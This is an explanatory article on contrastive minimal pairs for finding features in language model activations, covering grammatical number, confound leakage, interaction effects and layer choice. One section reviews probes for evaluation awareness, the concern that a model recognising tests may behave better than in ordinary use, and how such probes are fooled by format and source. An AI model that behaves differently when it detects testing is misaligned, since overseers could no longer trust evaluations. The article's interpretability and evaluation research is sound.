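# Contrastive minimal pairs for locating features in neural network activations

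## What a minimal pair can show about a network's activations

A contrastive minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one property and match in everything else the experimenter can control. For example, "The man in the park" and "The men in the park" differ only in grammatical number (singular or plural). Interpretability researchers run both inputs through a language model and compare the resulting activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. They want to find out whether the model encodes the property internally or whether its outputs merely vary with it.

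A model's internal state mixes many things at once, such as topic, tense and the identity of the latest word. Minimal pairs are attractive because subtracting the activations for one member from those for the other should remove whatever the two share. The remaining difference is harder to interpret than it looks, and many of the techniques developed for minimal pairs deal with this problem.

### Activations and directions

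Most current language models are transformers. Pythia-70m, a small open one, makes a convenient example, because Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced singular and plural subjects through it step by step. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words where the words are common and fragments where they are rare. A table gives each of its 50,304 tokens a vector, a list of 512 numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream at the token's position: a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Six layers follow. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. Both add their results to the stream:

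stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + perceptron output

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities for the next token. In "The man in the park", the subject's number is set by "man" at the second position, but the model predicts the verb from the fifth. Attention has to carry the number from the second position to the fifth for the model to make the verb agree with the subject.

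An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position. To compare activations, researchers mostly use the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. A direction is also just a vector in this space, and an input's score on it is the dot product of its activation with that vector. If the plural direction were (1, 2), an activation of (3, 1) would score 5 and an activation of (1, 0) would score 1. (Real directions have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.)

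Why should a property correspond to a direction at all? This is a working assumption, and it goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a simple form: the activation h is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. On that picture the activation for "men" contains a vector for plural, one for human, one for noun and so on. Subtract the activation for "man" and only plural minus singular is left. The subtraction cannot tell whether the network has a vector for plural, one for singular, or both. (Solinsky and Pakhomov found nearly all the marking on the plural side, with singular as the default.)

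The assumption has exceptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists plurality among the properties that researchers have found to be linear, but it also lists days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle. Networks therefore don't represent everything as directions. The weaker claim that they represent some things this way is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be set aside as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only when it specifies a model, location, property and dataset. Anyone who extracts a direction from minimal pairs is assuming that the hypothesis holds in one such specific case.

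### From phonology to tests of language models

The minimal pair comes from phonology. "Let" and "lit" differ in one vowel and mean different things, which shows that the two vowels count as distinct in English. Mid-twentieth-century linguists used such pairs to work out the sound systems of previously undescribed languages. Syntacticians adopted the idea, using pairs of sentences in which one is acceptable and the other is not. *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) gives the English example of "The man drinks coffee everyday" and "The man drink coffee everyday".

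Researchers then used minimal pairs to test language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) credits Linzen and colleagues with pioneering the approach in 2016, and describes BLiMP, the benchmark that later became standard, which covers 12 grammatical phenomena through 67 sentence patterns with 1,000 pairs each. The test adds up the log-probabilities a model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and the model passes if the acceptable sentence gets the higher total. The sentences in these pairs differ in acceptability, whereas "The man in the park" and "The men in the park" are both acceptable and differ in number. Work on activations uses both kinds of pair, and a direction for "grammatical" differs from a direction for "plural".

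Comparing probabilities makes sense within a pair and much less sense outside one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the reason formally. They write the probability of a string s as a sum over possible messages m and over whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically (g = 1) or made an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

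A likely message can therefore outweigh a grammatical error. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. A well-made pair keeps the message nearly constant, so its two sentences differ mostly in grammar. Hu and colleagues found that models assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When they pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences without pairing them, probability separated the two groups poorly. The AUROC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence gets a higher probability than a random ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75.

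Minimal-pair tests can mislead even as evidence about a model's outputs. In use, a model writes its own text, but in the test it ranks two sentences written by someone else, and it might not have produced either. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) tested English–German translation systems for two faults they hardly ever commit: replacing nouns with the German word for "thing", and using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative. A sound test should therefore have found almost no errors. But when the pairs came from human translations, small systems trained to imitate larger ones ranked the faulty sentence higher in 5.3% of cases for the first fault and 8.8% for the second. With pairs built from machine translations, which are closer to what the systems themselves write, the rates fell to 1.3% and 0.4%. Accuracy on ordinary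 subject-verb agreement also rose, from 91.4% to 97.9%. Some of that gain may come from easier sentences, as Vamvas and Sennrich partly concede, since machine translations contain fewer unusual constructions.

They ask for a hypothesis that was plausible before the test and for test sentences close to what the model receives or produces in use. Both conditions matter just as much for activations. A difference between two odd sentences may reflect how a network handles odd sentences.

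Even with better sentences, the test measures only outputs, so a correct ranking does not reveal which computation produced it. A model could choose "is" after "The man" by tracking the subject or by matching the verb to the nearest noun. Test designers rule out the second method by putting a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) does. After "The key to the cabinets", a model that follows the nearest noun gets the verb wrong. Other shortcuts remain possible, so identifying the computation requires looking inside the model.

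### Four claims

Results from minimal pairs can support claims of very different strength, and it is easy to slide from one to the next. For singular and plural subjects they are, from weakest to strongest in what they say about the network's internals:

1. The outputs differ. The model gives "are" more probability after "The men in the park" than after "The man in the park".
2. The activations differ. At some layer and position, the two inputs produce different vectors.
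3. Number is decodable in a way that carries over to new cases. A probe (a simple classifier or direction) built from some pairs sorts singular from plural subjects in sentences with other nouns and other wordings.
4. The network uses the encoded number. Changing it inside the network, and nothing else, changes the verb.

A difference in activations shows almost nothing by itself. "Man" and "men" have different rows in the embedding table, so their vectors differ before the first layer. They would differ even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about English. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes the general point that different prompts lead to different hidden states, and cites an earlier proof that this almost surely holds for transformers before any training. "The man in the park" and "The man in the bath" also give different activations,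 but that difference isn't evidence about number. Only the activations at tokens before the two inputs diverge, such as "The", are identical, because attention looks only backwards. A large difference isn't better evidence, since changing a word can move an activation a long way for reasons unrelated to the tested property.

### What many pairs add

The useful evidence is whether the difference in activations is the same from pair to pair. The difference for pair i can be written as dᵢ = v + eᵢ, where v is the part shared by every pair and eᵢ is the part specific to that pair, such as the effect of its particular nouns or sentence. A single pair gives only dᵢ, which isn't enough to separate v from eᵢ. Averaging over many pairs gives v plus the average of the eᵢ. If the eᵢ are unrelated to one another and average out to zero, their contribution shrinks with the square root of the number of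 pairs, so with a hundred pairs it is about a tenth of what it is with one.

One can also compare the differences with each other. Two random vectors with 512 entries typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so if "men" minus "man" and "tables" minus "table" have a similarity of 0.4, they share some component. Activations in real networks are less evenly spread than random vectors, so a careful comparison needs a baseline from the network's own activations.

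Averaging does not remove an accidental difference that all the pairs share. If every plural noun in the set ends in "s", then v contains the spelling as well as the number. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar problem using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active units, or dictionary features. One feature that separated plural from singular nouns responded mainly to plural nouns for people and other living things, such as "men", "children" and "babies". A researcher who had only "The child plays" and "The children play" could easily have labelled it "plural". The pairs therefore have to vary in everything except number, with nouns for objects as well as people, and irregular plurals as well as regular ones. Adding "one deer" and "two deer" would help because the noun is the same token in both, so any difference at its position must come from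 the word before it. The other nouns in the sentence should vary too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses 400 agreement pairs and balances the number of the distracting noun so that it does not predict the number of the subject.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of consistency on a large scale in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (COLING, January 2025). They ran 150,000 pairs in English, Chinese and Russian, covering 150 grammatical phenomena, through 104 models. For each pair, they subtracted the activation of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one, then measured the cosine similarity between the differences of different pairs. The differences were clearly more similar when pairs tested the same narrow phenomenon than when they tested different ones. This gap roughly halved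 with each step up to a broader grammatical category. Which pairs were similar was also fairly consistent across models. When the 1% of English pairs most similar to a given pair were listed for each of two models, the lists overlapped by 47% on average, compared with about 1% by chance. The overlap was 41% for Chinese and only 14% for Russian.

This is much better evidence than a difference in activations alone, but it doesn't show that models encode grammatical categories. Zhou and colleagues assume that the subtraction cancels everything except the tested phenomenon, though they acknowledge that existing datasets may violate this assumption. In their own examples, "Anne hasn't respected herself" and "Dana hasn't respected herself" are each paired with a version ending in "itself", and the two pairs give very similar differences. Because both pairs contrast the same two words, the similarity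 could come from those words and have little to do with agreement.

The way to exclude such explanations is to test a probe on material that does not share the accident. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to tell ordinary English sentences from copies that they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then applied it to test sentences that linguists had written, and to other languages. On Swedish sentences the probe for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, reached an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.66 for the model's own output probabilities. A probe that had learned only the look of damaged English could hardly have done that. The result also shows that the inside of a network can separate two classes more sharply than its outputs do. (On Dutch minimal pairs, output probabilities kept a slight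 lead, 86% against 84%.)

### Encoded and used

A property may be decodable from a network's activations without affecting what the network does next. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that a representation has formed as logically separate from the claim that the network uses it. The first requires that some linear function of the activation predict the property within a stated error on a stated set of inputs. The second requires that an intervention on the activation produce the corresponding change in the output. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) observes that most earlier studies of grammatical number had found encodings of it without examining whether the models relied on them.

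Minimal pairs suit this question because each member supplies the value that the other lacks. A researcher can replace an activation in one run with the matching activation from the other, a technique called activation patching, and see how the verb changes. Solinsky and Pakhomov did this with single dictionary features in Llama-3.1-8b, an open model from Meta. When the subject stood right before the verb, exchanging the value of one plural feature moved the balance between singular and plural verbs 88% or 96% of the way to that of the other member, depending on the direction of the exchange. With other words in between, the shift was between 33% and 69%. They also found that some features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m have no effect on the verb, even though a probe could read number from them.

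An effect on the output is also not quite enough to show that the model normally uses a feature for a given task. When Solinsky and Pakhomov switched on another feature in Pythia-70m by hand at the end of phrases such as "The man that the dog sees", the model reliably produced plural verbs. Without this intervention, however, the feature depended on whether the nearer noun, "dog", was singular or plural, and the model did not use it to make the verb agree with "man".

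## Building pairs that differ only in the tested property

Grammatical number is an easy property to build pairs for, because English usually marks it with a letter or two. Many properties that interest researchers have no such marker. One is evaluation context, meaning whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it does in ordinary use, so several groups have looked for signs of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in activations. A maths question from a benchmark and a message from a user differ in evaluation context, but they also differ in topic, length, layout and tone, and subtracting their activations mixes all of these differences together.

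### From a definition to a set of pairs

Building pairs starts with a definition precise enough to determine whether an input has the property. For example, "comes from an evaluation" is ambiguous when a student pastes an exam question into a chatbot, because the text comes from a test but nobody is testing the model. Two researchers who classify that prompt differently will build different pairs and may find different directions in the activations.

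Even a short, careful pair can change two things at once. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reused 16 pairs from an earlier study, in which one prompt contains "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". This changes both the context, from use to evaluation, and the model's partner, from (presumably) a human to an AI. A direction from these pairs could represent either change. Adding prompts with "a human evaluator" and "an AI customer" would help separate them.

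Whether the partner is an AI is a nuisance variable here, meaning anything other than the tested property that may differ between the two sides. The next step is to list as many of these variables as possible: length, layout, topic, tone, punctuation, rare words, telltale words. A short list can make the pairs seem better matched than they are. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separated test prompts from deployment prompts in a standard dataset with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length reached only 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so they concluded that the direction had picked up something meaningful. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) then classified the same dataset by word counts and reached 0.993. Words such as "choices" and "would" pointed to a test,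 and "write" and "me" to a user. Noël's classifier learned from labelled examples in that dataset and the direction did not, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But the two classes clearly differ in vocabulary, which prompt length and special-character counts barely measure.

Some nuisance variables are hard to separate from the tested property. Ungrammatical sentences usually sound worse than grammatical ones, but sentences can also sound bad because they describe something absurd. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes fitted on grammaticality pairs pick up a mixture of grammaticality and general acceptability, with grammaticality the stronger of the two. Using some pairs in which both sentences are absurd and others in which both are sensible would at least vary absurdity independently of grammaticality.

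Templates give the tightest control over how the texts in a pair differ. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, used statements such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", in which names and colours can change while every other word stays the same. However, the results may hold only for sentences of that kind.

Language models can write more varied pairs with little effort. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, had a model write 25 minimal-pair sentences for each target concept. But a model's writing patterns can add other differences between the sentences in a pair. If it makes every positive sentence a little longer or more formal, length or formality becomes a nuisance variable.

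Natural text lacks such habits but rarely contains close matches. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched 41,095 English sentences for words like "walk" that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and found only 78. The sentences around the noun "walk" still differ from those around the verb, so each word supplies a small contrast set (two groups that differ on average), and averaging has to cancel out the other differences.

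At the other extreme, a pair can consist of two single words. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *Concept Component Analysis* to evaluate a method that extracts concepts from activations without labels. They call a pair counterfactual when it changes only one concept, and they note that such pairs are hard to build even for human annotators. They used 27 pairs that Park and colleagues had derived in 2023 from a word-analogy test set. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the paired words and measured how closely the new method's features correlated with the classifier's output. The best version of their method reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders.

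Word pairs avoid every difficulty that sentences introduce, such as differences in topic and syntax. They also remove context, so they don't work for a property like evaluation context, which depends on the situation around a text. Because the pairs in that study define the right answer, any flaw in them affects every method's score.

Sentence pairs also need to be aligned, because an extra token in one sentence shifts everything after it. Researchers usually choose replacements that the model's tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens, and keep the text after the change identical so that both sentences end on the same token. In some pairs, only a number changes, such as the dose of a drug. Houghton and colleagues similarly treated "walk" and "walking" as separate items, because pooling them could have made the noun and verb groups differ in their tokens as well as their grammar. Noël's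 program checks that the shared text is identical byte for byte, which Noël added after a change in line endings altered a result.

Pairs should vary in topic, sentence structure and the wording of the property itself, since the direction can change a good deal with the phrase that expresses the property. This variation must be the same among the positive and negative examples. Ten pairs about cooking and ten about law are fine, but if all the positives are about cooking and all the negatives are about law, the property is confounded with topic.

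People should then read a random sample. It helps to give a reader both members of a pair without labels and ask for every difference between them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking whether the two members still make the same request, and including control pairs whose members are identical. The activations of an identical pair should differ by zero, or very nearly zero given rounding, so any larger difference points to a fault in the recording.

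Before extracting anything, the researcher sets some of the pairs aside for testing. A random split is usually too easy. If "The man in the park" is in the training set and "The man in the bath" is in the test set, a probe can succeed by memorising "man". Shu divided the material by name, with 128 groups of names for training, 32 for development and 64 for testing, and no name in more than one part. Success on the test groups therefore shows generalisation to new names, but not to new colours or templates, because those were the same throughout. To test generalisation to new nouns, topics, templates or sources, the researcher has to keep all the pairs that share one in the same part of the split. Different versions of one text must also stay together.

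### Absence or opposite

The negative member of a pair can lack the property or express its opposite, and the choice affects what the subtraction leaves. Suppose that a neutral text has activation b, that the property adds a vector v₊ and that its opposite adds v₋. Then:

property minus neutral = v₊

property minus opposite = v₊ − v₋

The pairs in Heidari and colleagues' study are of the second kind, contrasting opposites. Both prompts state who is speaking to the model, so the presence of such a statement cancels out. If the negative prompts had not mentioned the speaker, they would have been shorter, and the difference would have included the presence of the statement. Opposites are easier to match in form, but v₊ − v₋ could come entirely from one side. A network might represent "evaluator" strongly and have nothing special for "real user", or the reverse. Adding a neutral third version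 ("You are talking to someone:") as a baseline gives a separate vector for each side. A cosine similarity near −1 between these vectors would mean that the network treats the property as a scale with two ends. A similarity near zero would mean that it has two different concepts, and a single direction fits neither very well.

When a property has no natural opposite, the negatives have to be texts that lack it, and it matters how similar they are to the positives in other ways. Text about JSON, a format for storing data, has no opposite, for example. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested detectors for ten concepts of this kind on a benchmark with random negatives, which are about other topics, and hard negatives, which stay on the topic but avoid the concept, such as code that handles data without mentioning JSON. The directions from model-written minimal pairs had a mean AUROC of 0.892 on all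 negatives and 0.856 on the hard ones alone. A rival method, in which a language model trained for the purpose answers questions about an activation, fell from 0.877 to 0.756. The hard-negative figures are rough because each concept had only two to eight hard negatives, but the size of the rival's drop suggests that it relied partly on the topic. The topic can also get mixed into a direction if the negatives used to build it are too different from the positives. For example, a direction built by contrasting JSON files with love letters represents programming in general as well as JSON.

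### How a nuisance variable leaks into the direction

The leak has a simple formula. Write y = 1 for an input with the property and y = 0 for one without it. Write z = 1 or 0 for the presence or absence of a nuisance variable, such as a multiple-choice layout. If their effects on the activation h add up, then

h = b + y·v + z·u + e

where b is a common baseline, v the vector for the property, u the vector for the nuisance variable, and e everything else, which is assumed to have the same average on both sides. Let the nuisance variable occur in a share p₁ of the positives and p₀ of the negatives. The two averages are

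mean of positives = b + v + p₁u + average of e

mean of negatives = b + p₀u + average of e

and the difference of means is

d = v + (p₁ − p₀)u

Suppose that 90% of the evaluation prompts and 10% of the deployment prompts are multiple-choice. If evaluation shifts the activations by v and multiple-choice layout shifts them by u, the difference between the two groups' mean activations is d = v + 0.8u. Let v and u be perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. Compared with a free-text deployment prompt, a free-text evaluation prompt scores v·d = 1 higher along d, and a multiple-choice deployment prompt scores u·d = 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 higher. The deployment prompt therefore scores as the clearer case of evaluation. The direction would still do well on a test set with the same 90–10 split, because layout predicts the label there.

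Collecting more prompts does not change the term (p₁ − p₀)u, but balancing the nuisance variable across the two sides can remove it. When p₁ = p₀, the term is zero regardless of the size of u, so u does not need to be measured. The nuisance variable can be common, as long as it is equally common on both sides. For example, Nguyen and colleagues split the correct answers in their training sets evenly between the letters A and B so that the letter would not contribute to the direction.

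Pairing gives this balance exactly for anything the two members share, while independent samples give it only on average. If someone draws 16 positives and 16 negatives separately, and half of all texts have the nuisance variable, p₁ and p₀ will typically differ by about 0.18. That is enough to matter when u is much longer than v, and Houghton and colleagues' measurements suggest that it often is. They found that word identity accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation among average activations for words used as nouns and verbs, depending on the model, while the difference between noun and verb accounted for only 4% to 8%. Slightly different vocabularies on the two sides could therefore outweigh the grammatical difference.

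With several nuisance variables, the formula has one leak term for each, and the researcher must balance each variable separately. Balancing layout, for example, does not balance tone. The researcher can check only the variables on the list, which is another reason to make the list long.

### When effects do not add

All of this rests on additivity: the property must have the same effect on the activation whatever the nuisance variable is doing. If the two interact, the model of the activation needs another term:

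h = b + y·v + z·u + y·z·x + e

The vector x appears only when the property and the nuisance variable occur together. In a balanced set, where both shares equal p, the difference of means is v + p·x, so balancing removes u but not x. This difference is the property's average effect over one mixture of texts, and another mixture would give another direction. In the worst case, with x = −2v and p = ½, the average is zero even though the property has a strong effect in every pair.

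Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone subtracted the activations of a language model. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) recounts how the nineteenth-century scientist Franciscus Donders compared the time people take to react to a signal with the time they take when they must also choose a response. He took the extra time as the duration of the choice. Brain imaging researchers later adopted this method, which they called cognitive subtraction. They scan people doing two tasks that differ in one mental component, subtract one scan from the other, and assign the remaining activity to that component. The method assumes that adding a component leaves the others unchanged, an assumption called pure insertion.

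Friston and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that pure insertion does not hold for the brain and proposed factorial designs, which vary two components independently to measure their interaction. Their example was naming objects, which involves recognising an object and retrieving the sound of its name. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal region, which responds to objects, but it strongly changed that region's response to recognised objects. A subtraction that isolated name retrieval would have missed the region's part in naming. A later imaging experiment, *Are brain functions really additive* (1999), found that the activity compound subtraction assigned to individual tasks differed significantly from the activity those tasks produced against a simple baseline.

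The same check is much easier in a network, where one can record every activation and repeat any input exactly. It takes four texts. Let m₁₁ be the activation with both property and nuisance variable, m₁₀ with the property alone, m₀₁ with the nuisance variable alone and m₀₀ with neither. Then

x = (m₁₁ − m₀₁) − (m₁₀ − m₀₀)

One bracket is the effect of the property when the nuisance variable is present, and the other is the effect of the property when it is absent. If the effects of the property and the nuisance variable add, the brackets are equal and x is zero.

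Shu ran this check on three small models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. In one task the two factors were the colours of two people, each with two possible values. Shu coded the values as a and b, each +1 or −1, and wrote the activation as

h = μ + aA + bB + abI

Here μ is the average over the four texts, A and B are the effects of the two colours, and I is the interaction. The product ab is +1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ, so I encodes whether the two people have the same colour. Its share of the variation is ‖I‖² / (‖A‖² + ‖B‖² + ‖I‖²), where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In the attention outputs of the middle layers, this share was 49%, 82% and 65% in the three models. Changing one person's colour moved the activation in partly or largely opposite directions depending on the other person's colour, with cosine similarities of −0.38, −0.82 and −0.60 between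 the two effects. A difference of means over a perfectly balanced set would have cancelled most of the change in two of the models.

For number agreement, by contrast, the interaction stayed below 10% at every depth Shu sampled, and the corresponding similarities in the middle layers were 0.98, 0.79 and 0.70. The subtraction is therefore roughly safe for grammatical number, but not for who has which colour. This makes sense, since a model that must track a relation between two facts can hardly store each fact as though the other were absent.

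Houghton and colleagues found that the effects of a word and its grammatical category don't always simply add either. They wrote the average activation of word i in class c as the sum of an overall mean, a word effect, a class effect and an interaction between word and class. In six models, the interaction was almost absent at the embedding layer and grew with depth. For nouns and verbs, it reached 10% to 24% of the variation, compared with 4% to 8% for the class effect. For subjects and objects, the two were about equal. Being a verb therefore changes the activations of "walk" somewhat differently from those of other words, and an averaged verb direction omits these differences. Even after the researchers removed both the word effect and the shared class direction, a probe trained on the activations of a single word in Pythia-1.4B could still tell its noun uses from its verb uses with 94%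 accuracy on average.

Some interaction may be unavoidable. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class effects were purely additive. Networks with a nonlinear layer still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, accounting for a median of about half a percent of the variation. Additivity is a matter of degree, so it makes sense to measure x for the most important nuisance variables and, if x is large, to report the effect separately for each value of the variable.

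### Crossing evaluation context with prompt format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied a factorial design to the example of evaluation context. Earlier probes had mostly learned from benchmark questions on one side and chat messages on the other, so that p₁ was close to 1 and p₀ close to 0 for benchmark layout. Devbunova crossed the context with the format, which gives four kinds of prompt:

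- benchmark questions, from the knowledge, science and maths tests MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (evaluation, benchmark format);
- opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations (evaluation, casual format);
- first messages that people had sent to a chatbot, from the ShareGPT collection (deployment, casual format);
- the same kind of ShareGPT messages, which the language model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as multiple-choice or structured word problems (deployment, benchmark format).

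Before matching, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user messages. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of user messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. This matching covered only the main contrast, so the dialogue lines stayed shorter and the rewrites slightly longer.

For each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions against user messages, and another on all four kinds. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token. The leakage formula, which is for differences of means, doesn't apply to them exactly, but they face the same problem: if context and format always change together in training, no method can tell from those data which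 of the two it has found. At layer 24 the probes classified the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

| Training | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | User messages | User messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual two kinds | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe tracked the format almost perfectly and misclassified both of the new cells. Results at other layers were nearly identical. Tone was not responsible, because the probe still classified user messages as deployment almost every time after DeepSeek-V3 made them formal and academic without changing their layout.

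A confound can hide an effect as well as create one. DeepSeek-V3 was supposed to produce controlled rewrites, but it sometimes filled in an answer below the question, which nearly hid the effect. With those answers present, the usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed them, it classified 94% to 95% as evaluation.

Training on all four kinds looks like a cure. For a difference of means the equivalent step is to average the effect of context over the two formats,

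½[(m₁₁ − m₀₁) + (m₁₀ − m₀₀)]

with each m now standing for the average activation of one kind of prompt. This removes the format vector even if the four groups differ in size. What it cannot remove is anything that still goes with the label, and in these data the source does. All the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, began as ShareGPT messages. None of the evaluation prompts did. For the variable "comes from ShareGPT", p₁ is 0 and p₀ is 1, which is the largest leak the formula allows.

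Devbunova tested the second probe on a fifth of the same data, so its 7.2% error rate shows that it works on new items from familiar sources. The probe may have learned to recognise the topics ShareGPT users ask about and MuTual's scripted small talk. Its perfect score on the MuTual lines supports this suspicion, because they are evaluation prompts only by origin. Devbunova kept just the first line of each dialogue, without the reasoning task that makes MuTual a test, and describes the result as an approximation. A line such as "Good morning, did you sleep well?" gives little indication of an evaluation, so a probe that gets every such line right is probably recognising the material.

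Nayan and colleagues asked 32 models directly whether prompts from Devbunova's dataset came from an evaluation. The best reached an AUROC of 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, reached 0.491, no better than guessing. A model might represent the context internally without reporting it. But the same result would be expected if the prompts contained little evidence of context and the probe had relied on their source. Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on a different dataset, and the AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above on reworded versions of held-out prompts. Rewording can rule out a dependence on exact phrases, but it keeps the subject matter, and those prompts also all came from one dataset.

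A better test would break the link between label and source. Noël's design does this for the training material. It crosses six ways of framing a prompt as an evaluation with six ways of framing it as deployment, and puts identical task text inside both framings. Every task then occurs equally often under each label, so neither its topic nor its origin can influence the direction. The framings themselves can still influence it, so the design uses several of each.

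Researchers should then test the direction on sources they did not use to build it. Heidari and colleagues applied the direction from their 16 short pairs to real user messages from the WildChat collection and to questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In each of six models, the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7. This result cannot come from memorising either source. However, all the deployment prompts came from WildChat and all the evaluation prompts from MASK, so the direction could still have separated the two sets by some incidental feature of benchmark prose.

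To close that gap, each unfamiliar source would have to include examples with both labels. For example, the deployment prompts could be exam questions that students have pasted into chatbots, and the test prompts could be questions from the same exams, in the same layout, taken from a test of the model. The questions themselves would no longer differ, so the surrounding conversation or instructions would have to supply the evidence of context. A probe that had learned the sources should fall to about 0.5 on this set, while one that had learned the context should keep most of its accuracy.

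## Choosing the layer, token position and unit to record

Even well-matched pairs leave many activations to search. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 20-token sentence produces 640 residual-stream vectors of 4,096 numbers each, not counting activations inside the layers. Most of these vectors may contain nothing about the tested property, and with so many, some will differ between the two sides of a pair by chance.

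### Token position

Recording at the changed word usually shows a large difference in activations, but much of it only reflects the word's identity. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, activations in a prompt's first sentence can't reflect a sign of testing that appears only in the last sentence.

A later word that both members share, like "deer" in "one deer" and "two deer", avoids the first problem, because any difference there must have arrived through attention. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) traced one such difference through the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, using "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Phi-2 continues the first as food ("too spicy for the child") and the second as an animal ("shivering in the snow"). Tuomi patched single activations from the cold-dog run into the hot-dog run and measured the probability that a food word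 came next, which was 0.16 without patching.

| Position of the replacement | Layer 2 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "was" | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Somewhere between these layers, attention carried the food meaning from "dog" to "was". Replacing "hot" made little difference even at layer 2, because attention had already copied its content to "dog". The activation at "dog" still differs in a food-related way at layer 20, but by then the model's output hardly depends on it. The right position to record therefore depends on the layer, and a difference can be detectable in an activation while having little effect on the output. This result comes from one prompt in one model, and Tuomi treats the patching as a qualitative trace.

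Tuomi also measured how an unmatched word affects the difference in activations between two sentences. One sentence described reading a novel and the other watching a lecture, and each ended in "boring" or "dull". When both ended in the same adjective, the difference at that word had a length of 3 to 5 at layer 1. When one ended in "boring" and the other in "dull", the length was about 30, and the adjective swap dominated the difference until the last few layers. The two words mean nearly the same thing, but the early layers process the current token heavily.

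The last token is a popular choice because attention can bring information to it from the whole text. But the model also predicts the next token there, and the difference in activations may mostly reflect that prediction. At "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", Phi-2 predicts "is" in both cases, and the difference relates to places on one side and money on the other. One token later, at "is", the predictions diverge, and the difference relates to "Tokyo" and "yen". Someone looking there for the relation between the country and its capital would find the answer instead.

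Averaging activations over all tokens suits properties that run through a whole text, such as formality, but dilutes local ones. If a property shifts the activations by v at k of n tokens, the average shifts by only (k/n)v, so a plural noun that affects one position in twenty shifts it by v/20. It is also sensible to leave the first token out of the average, because many transformers give it a very large activation. In Phi-2 at layer 8, the first token's activation has a norm of 941, against about 45 for each of the others, so in a 20-token text its norm exceeds the sum of the other nineteen.

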